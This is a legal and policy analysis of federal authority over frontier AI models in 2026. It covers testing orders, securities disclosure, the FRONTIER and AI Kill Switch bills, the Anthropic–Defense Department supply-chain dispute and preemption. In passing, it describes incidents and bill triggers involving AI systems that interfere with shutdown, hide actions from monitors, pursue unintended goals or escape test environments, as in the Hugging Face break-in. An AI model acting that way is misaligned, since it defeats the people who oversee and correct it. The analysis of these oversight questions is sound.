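No federal law requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to test it, report on it or get approval before releasing it. The government runs a voluntary testing scheme, and securities law punishes listed companies that mislead investors about safety. Two bills introduced in July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary shut a model down, but neither has become law.

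### The June 2026 testing order

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In his own order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump asks for early access to models but does not require anyone to give it.

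The order tells several agencies to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had no unusual hacking skill would not qualify.

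A participating developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may wait longer. Suppose the invented developer Alder AI finishes a model on March 1. The government could test it until the end of March, and the partners might then spend April repairing their own software before anyone else gets access. An earlier draft of the order set a longer window, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed that draft (The Washington Times, 2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

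The order imposes no penalty on a developer that declines to take part, and it expressly gives no authority for a compulsory licence or permit. A high test score makes a model "covered", but no score makes it unfit for release, so a developer can't fail the tests. In August the White House said it would not publish the details of the framework, which only a select group of companies would know (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what the government asks of a company or whether it treats competitors alike.

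The order also leaves every agency's existing powers intact, so an agency can still order a cooperating developer to withdraw its model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company worked with the US and British governments and private groups to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic still received the Commerce Department's export-control letter three days after the release.

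Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. No neutral body examined this disagreement before the order took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

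Congress had already considered the legal gap behind this order. As Rozenshtein points out, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

### Voluntary testing in practice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does much of the government's technical work on models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The testing began under Biden. CAISI's remit is therefore wider than the June order's, but it can't block a release, and the order gives the NSA the final say on which models are covered.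 Commerce is only one of the agencies involved in the new tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

People who do have power over a release could still use CAISI's findings. A state attorney general could use a published test result to justify requesting an injunction, and a board member could cite it in an argument with management. But administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

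Developers may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. The clearest example is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, which two White House offices had requested. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

By August, ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it had not specified. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* similarly described a federal programme called Gold Eagle as close to a gate on the most capable models. Neither identifies a statute that makes the gate binding, though both may fairly describe the pressure on companies. A developer that ignored a request and released its model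 would have broken no rule. The government would then have to use another power against it, such as the disputed export rules, or move its contracts to other companies.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 that includes safety assessments by internal and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary but allows for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

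### What a listed developer must tell investors

Anthropic took on federal disclosure duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that goes public must file a registration statement describing its business and the main risks of investing in it, and then file regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these duties, which cover facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A model's safety can be such a fact, because an accident or a long delay could cost the company a lot of money.

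Anthropic described its Frontier Red Team's tests and its case-by-case release decisions in the registration statement. In doing so, it warned investors that safety decisions may reduce revenue, and it also made factual claims about how it works. If the team had stopped these tests before the offering, investors who lost money could sue over the false statement.

Investors would have a fairly easy case to prove. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for an important false statement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For statements in later reports, investors generally have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

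A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed and didn't disclose the flaw. A federal appeals court let investors sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned that its agents "could" escape from a test when it knew that they already had.

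A company often faces less legal risk if it says nothing. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never discusses a particular kind of test may therefore have no duty under that rule to reveal a bad result.

None of this gives the SEC authority over models. It can seek penalties for a false filing and issue a "stop order" against a defective registration statement, but a stop order only halts the sale of the company's shares. Suppose Alder truthfully tells investors that its next model might help criminals attack hospitals and that it will release the model anyway. Alder would have met its duty under securities law, and investors who dislike the plan could sell their shares.

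Securities law doesn't favour caution either, because investors can lose money from a delay as well as from a disaster. If Alder's chief executive announced a June launch knowing that the safety team had postponed it to December, stockholders could sue over that statement too. In practice, the law affects safety because directors and lawyers must check what the company says, which may bring a neglected problem to the board's attention.

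### Putting a release to a stockholder vote

Stockholders in a listed company can try to put a question to a vote of all stockholders through the federal proxy rules, which govern how companies ask for votes. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying stockholder's proposal in its annual meeting materials. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, the stockholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading couldn't qualify until November 2027.

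The company may leave out stockholder proposals about its "ordinary business", which usually includes decisions about when to launch a product. The exception is for proposals that raise a significant social issue and don't try to manage the company in detail. In January 2024 the SEC's staff refused to let Apple exclude a union federation's proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI, and 37.5% of the votes cast at the annual meeting supported it. A request for a report on how the board reviews dangerous models would have a good chance of meeting the same test, but a demand that Anthropic hold back its next model until July would probably fail it. The staff largely stopped ruling on such disputes for the 2025–26 season, so a stockholder whose proposal a company leaves out may have to go to court.

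Even a stockholder proposal that passes usually only advises the board. Delaware stockholders can adopt binding bylaws, but in a 2008 case about the software company CA, the state's supreme court held that a bylaw can't force directors into decisions that might breach their duties. A bylaw requiring the board to read an outside safety report before approving a release would be much easier to defend than one forbidding the release.

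At Anthropic, voting power is a bigger obstacle because the co-founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Public investors could all vote for a proposal and still lose, though a large minority vote might embarrass the directors.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill contains duties like those that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, but it also includes a power to halt a model, which none of those states has.

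Larger developers would have more duties. Anyone who trains a model above the state laws' computing threshold would have to publish a report on it by its release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include any loss of control over a model, even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also need to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow it. Unlike the state laws, the bill would require a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to set minimum standards for these frameworks, so a developer couldn't comply by writing weak rules and following them.

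"Very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, including risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The verifier would have to report at least every six months, and the under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

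The verifier has no veto. If it recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that fails to answer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't directly penalise one that answers and rejects the advice. Commerce's regulations could specify when a fix becomes compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, who can then issue an emergency order.

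### Two emergency powers compared

The other bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), introduced in the House by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The table compares that order with the one in the FRONTIER Act, using the texts as introduced.

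| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing |
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency |
| How fast | At once, on a preliminary finding, for up to 45 days; then renewable orders of up to 90 days | At once, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
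| Appeal within the department | Hearing on request within 10 days; decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Appeal to a court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
| Internal use | Covered | Probably not covered before release |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

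The FRONTIER Act's threshold for action is lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the test already covers a model that creates a material risk of a deadly attack at some later date, because the risk is present now. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but a secretary would have a serious argument for acting early. Early action is useful if the evidence is good, but the wording also leaves room for an order based on a vague fear.

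Developers get some protections against this, none of which Anthropic got from the June letter. The secretary has to explain the basis for the order, give the company a chance to fix the problem unless time is too short, and state what would end the restriction. At the hearing, the department must share its evidence and show that it is adequate.

But a company can't bring an ordinary court challenge until the secretary issues a final order. Suppose Commerce shuts down Alder's model on June 1 and Alder asks for a hearing the same day. Commerce has until July 1 to decide, and the preliminary order can then last another week. By then the model may have been offline for 37 days, about twice as long as Fable 5 was. If the secretary lets the order lapse without issuing a final one, Alder could bring only a constitutional claim. The secretary can't repeat the order on the same facts, but a company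 could still lose its lead over a rival during a single unreviewable suspension of five weeks. A better bill would let a judge review the preliminary order within days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office presents this as a limit on the whole federal government. The limit would probably stop Commerce from using an export letter to address such a risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from Chinese military intelligence, could argue that the limit didn't apply, and the courts would have to decide what the real reason was.

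### How the Kill Switch Act differs

The Kill Switch Act covers an AI system if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if its operator offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The homeland security secretary would update these definitions every year.

The phrase "such technology" is ambiguous in a potentially serious way. If it means a particular model, the act might not cover a new model until long after its release, because the model will have earned nothing in the previous year. If it means the company's large AI systems in general, a new model is covered from its first day. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, and the secretary could settle the matter by rule.

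The act is triggered by a covered incident rather than a forecast. Such an incident occurs when a system interferes with a shutdown command, hides its actions from a monitor, pursues a goal its developer never intended, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. Some of these are far less serious than anything in the FRONTIER Act, and the department could act on them before anyone was hurt. Its response must be proportionate, so a minor incident might justify slowing a system or suspending one customer's account but would be unlikely to justify a complete shutdown.

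Even an alarming test result would not be enough for an order, because the definition excludes incidents during structured testing. This exclusion also creates a gap for accidents inside companies. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the break-in began inside a test with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any incident that affects outsiders.

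The two bills would therefore work best together. The FRONTIER Act could stop a dangerous model before release, but its first order would not be subject to ordinary court review. The Kill Switch Act would ensure that a way to turn a model off exists and would allow a quick appeal to a court, but it would mostly apply after a system is in use and has misbehaved.

### Plans from Cantwell and Amodei

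Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7, 2026. Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk.

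Cantwell's plan would create a stop power if a developer couldn't release a model until an auditor had confirmed that it meets the standards. The developer would then need a way to appeal. If the audit only has to take place, the plan is a process rule. A bill would have to settle which of these applies. MeriTalk describes no emergency order or appeal procedure. The plan does deal with some internal risks, since the standards would address agents that escape from secure testing environments.

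Dario Amodei asked for a government veto more directly in an essay published days before the order against Fable 5. He argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. According to Rozenshtein, he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a broader law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as deployment. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period goes further into internal use than either House bill, because it would apply even if no customer had seen the model and no one had found an emergency. Amodei opposes a general pause.

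Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. The worry is reasonable, since a company with thousands of employees can hire evaluators and lawyers and wait two months more easily than a start-up can. The details of the proposals weaken this objection somewhat. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties start at $1 billion of AI spending, and its verification duty starts at $10 billion, so they fall mainly on established companies. A waiting period for much stronger models would also slow the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up.

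The risk of favouritism seems greater where officials have discretion. A secretary who can suspend one company's model on a preliminary finding can help its competitors, even unintentionally. Published standards, equal treatment of comparable models and quick access to a judge would protect small developers better than abandoning the power to halt a model.

The European Commission already has a comparable power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models there. It can evaluate a model, require changes, and tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act without finding an emergency, but it doesn't approve models in advance. Its power over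 internal work is doubtful, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that loses access to Europe can keep selling the same model in the United States.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress could still pass the Kill Switch Act before its session ends in early January 2027, as Lieu has urged. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lieu will join the House leadership, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

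Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but not its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill may therefore lose the Republican support that made it unusual.

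On December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should include. Proposals ranged from incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws.

A deal would need Republican votes, because Democrats won 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

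## When the federal government wants a model the developer will not supply

The emergency powers before Congress would let officials stop a model, but in early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use one more freely. Anthropic supplied it with Claude but wouldn't let the military use the model for every lawful purpose. The department threatened to compel the company, then cut it out of defence business instead. Current law probably wouldn't have let the department get everything it wanted by compulsion.

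### Two restrictions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

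The department did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn it wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

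Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation online and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that last order.

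On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What a designation does

A supply-chain designation lets a department keep a supplier's products out of its systems, including products supplied through other contractors. Differences between the two statutes decided the court cases.

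| | Section 3252 (title 10) | Section 4713 (title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Yes, except in urgent cases |
| Court that reviews it | Federal district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
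| Result for Anthropic | Struck down August 27, 2026 | Upheld September 25, 2026 |

The Defense Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* noted in April that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

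Neither statute lets the department take a model or change the terms on which a company sells it. Anthropic kept both restrictions and continued selling Claude to everyone else. The measures were still a serious punishment. Anthropic estimated that they would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 if they all took effect, although that figure includes the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced online.

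The government did make one demand for supply. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. The power to exclude a supplier doesn't let the government force it to keep working. But Amodei had already offered to help the department move to another vendor, so the threat was never tested.

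### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

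The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe it. She pointed to Michael's email about a deal and to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, made three days before he called Anthropic a danger. Using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

She also rejected the technical case for the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides when to install it. The government also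 conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Lin held that, under the statute, a supplier who openly insists on contract terms isn't an "adversary" bent on sabotage. The department had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, and its risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a threat, because no one had shown that the matter was urgent.

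The Northern District of California objected to the punishment but did not question the government's right to choose its suppliers, so under its ruling the department can still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On the central question, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company "manipulates" a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered the manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk.

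The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused some requests from government users and that Anthropic had raised questions about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Both look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The refusals she discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The questions about the operation came from one executive speaking to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

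On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the department had satisfied due process by giving notice promptly and hearing the company's objections afterwards. Anthropic (2026) states in its brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, more than two weeks after the department issued it. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its decision on June 3.

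Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

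Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling stretches the statute to cover "every government contractor" and conflicts with the circuit's precedents on due process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The due-process argument is strong because the same court held in August, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a list of Chinese military companies.

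The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision has been reported since. Until the court decides, defence contractors have to treat the section 4713 order as binding, even though the California court has permanently blocked the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

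### Is a supplier with limits a security risk?

The government's worry is reasonable, though its language is overheated. A commander who relies on Claude to help run a missile defence needs to know that it will work, and Anthropic has said there are things it won't help with. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so a critical system might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses.

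Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model after it is installed, but the company could still train the next version differently. Testing before installation should catch most changes, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in a rare battlefield situation. Still, every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and any of them could do so secretly. Anthropic had told the department exactly which uses it objected to, so the department knew what to test for.

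The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also too broad. A drone maker that caps its aircraft's altitude for safety deliberately limits what the product does, so the Defense Department could treat the cap as a supply-chain risk. The statute does require that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available, but these limits mean little if courts defer heavily to the secretary on both. The department could have bought from another vendor and told its contractors to do the same. Henderson and Lin seem to have the stronger argument, but for now the majority's view binds contractors.

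### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a federal power to compel the supply of a model. Its first title lets the president require a company to accept orders that promote the national defence and to fill them before anyone else's. Departments do this routinely by placing "rated" orders. The government pays for what it gets, and the supplier may not charge it higher prices or impose worse terms than comparable customers receive. Wilful refusal is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a large developer far more than the fine.

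Suppose Alder AI, a fictional developer, rents its standard model to banks and has no spare computing capacity. The Army places a rated order under the Defense Production Act for a month's use. Alder has to serve the Army first, and if a bank sues over the delay, the act protects Alder from paying damages. The act fits this kind of order well because the product is already on sale.

Anthropic's case was different, because the department already had Claude Gov and wanted it on other terms. Under Commerce regulations, a supplier may generally reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic had applied the two restrictions to the department from the beginning, so it could plausibly call them regular terms. The government would answer that the regulations let Commerce direct a supplier to accept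 the order anyway, and that the act entitles the government to the product even if the seller objects to its plans. Anthropic would not have had to do any engineering, because the restrictions existed only in the written usage policy. This would be the government's best case, and it could win.

The federal government would have a much harder time if Claude itself refused a task, because Anthropic would then have to train a different model, a service it doesn't offer. In the nearest precedent, which involved another law, a magistrate judge ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, arguing in part that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The government withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, and no appeals court ruled on the question. Anthropic could make a similar objection to an order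 to train away its model's values, but it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

A model that the developer has never sold is probably the hardest for the government to obtain. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. Commerce could try to override that exemption too, but it would then be using a law about priority among customers to take a product that was never sold.

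Hegseth never carried out his threat. If he did so now, he would have to explain why the military needs a product that he has banned as dangerous. He had also told Anthropic that many other vendors would accept his terms, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department as Anthropic's collapsed. The act doesn't strictly require the government to show that it has no alternative, but a judge would notice the other vendors. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

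### Export controls on models

Export controls can restrict the supply of a model but can't compel it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

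When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore had no general rule on model weights to apply, so it wrote to a single company instead. For the reasons given earlier, export law probably does not cover someone who only types questions into a chatbot.

A developer would also find it hard to contest such a letter in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. That statute lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action, and Anthropic used it successfully in California. Without it, the developer would have to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority. The second claim rarely succeeds. Lin rejected Anthropic's version of it against Trump's directive, though she ruled for the company on almost everything else.

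### Requests without legal force

Officials can sometimes get what they want without any of these powers, as the White House did when OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. No statute required OpenAI to agree, but Anthropic had received a binding order over Fable 5 only two weeks earlier.

In principle, the Constitution limits this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats of legal action to suppress speech. A developer relying on that case would have to show that the request carried a threat and that releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. It would also have to be willing to sue the government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. OpenAI complied, so no court has considered the question.

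Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos before announcing it in April 2026 and later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using the model that month. The government thus obtained Anthropic's strongest hacking model by agreement while defending in court its decision to treat the company as a security risk.

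### Whether a safety veto is a defence

A board or committee can refuse the government when the government is acting as a customer. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) vetoed the sale of a model to the military, the Defense Department could buy from another developer. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it might also designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk, but OpenAI would keep the model.

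The veto is no defence against a lawful order to supply. Suppose the department placed a valid rated order for a model that OpenAI had been selling until the SSC halted sales. The committee's authority rests on a contract and on Delaware law, and a valid federal statute prevails over both. No judge would enforce the veto at the nonprofit's request, because that would mean ordering the company to break federal law, and the Defense Production Act would protect the company from damages for complying. Directors who knowingly defied the order would be in the same legal position as the directors of Massey Energy. The charter clause that requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission doesn't permit them to break the law for it.

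The directors could still challenge the order in court, and in a case like Anthropic's they would have much to contest. They would probably have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

The timing of a veto could matter more than its wording. If a committee stops a model before the company has sold it to anyone, the company can say that it doesn't supply the product, which is a ground for refusing the government's order under the Commerce regulations. Once the model is on sale, the company loses that argument and can only dispute the terms.

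## When federal law displaces state AI rules

Federal law takes precedence over state safety laws such as California's SB 53, as it does over a committee's veto, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that could displace those laws. The Trump administration has instead tried to weaken state AI laws through an executive order, lawsuits, a threat to withhold funding and a new interpretation of consumer-protection law. These efforts have pressured the states, but none is known to have produced a ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law.

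### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause stopped state attorneys general from applying their consumer-protection guidelines to airfare advertisements. A federal statute that barred states from requiring reports on catastrophic AI risk would displace parts of California's SB 53 in the same way.

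Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government alone regulates the radiation hazards of nuclear plants. The Court still upheld California's moratorium on new plants because the state's reason was economic. Without a permanent site for nuclear waste, a plant might become too expensive to run. If Congress set up a licensing system for frontier models like the one for nuclear plants, a state probably couldn't require its own safety permit for a release.

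Conflict preemption has two forms. The first is impossibility, where a company can't obey both state and federal law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients sued makers of a generic drug under state law for failing to warn them of a side effect. Federal law required the makers to copy the brand-name drug's label, so they couldn't add a stronger warning on their own, and the patients lost. An AI developer would be in the same position if a federal order required it to supply a model to the Army and a state court order barred it from supplying that model to anyone.

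The second form is obstacle preemption, where a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that Honda should have put an airbag in a 1987 car. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers phase in a mix of airbags and automatic seat belts, and the Court held that a state duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. If Congress let AI developers choose among several safeguards because it wanted a similar mix, a state law requiring one of them might create the same kind of obstacle.

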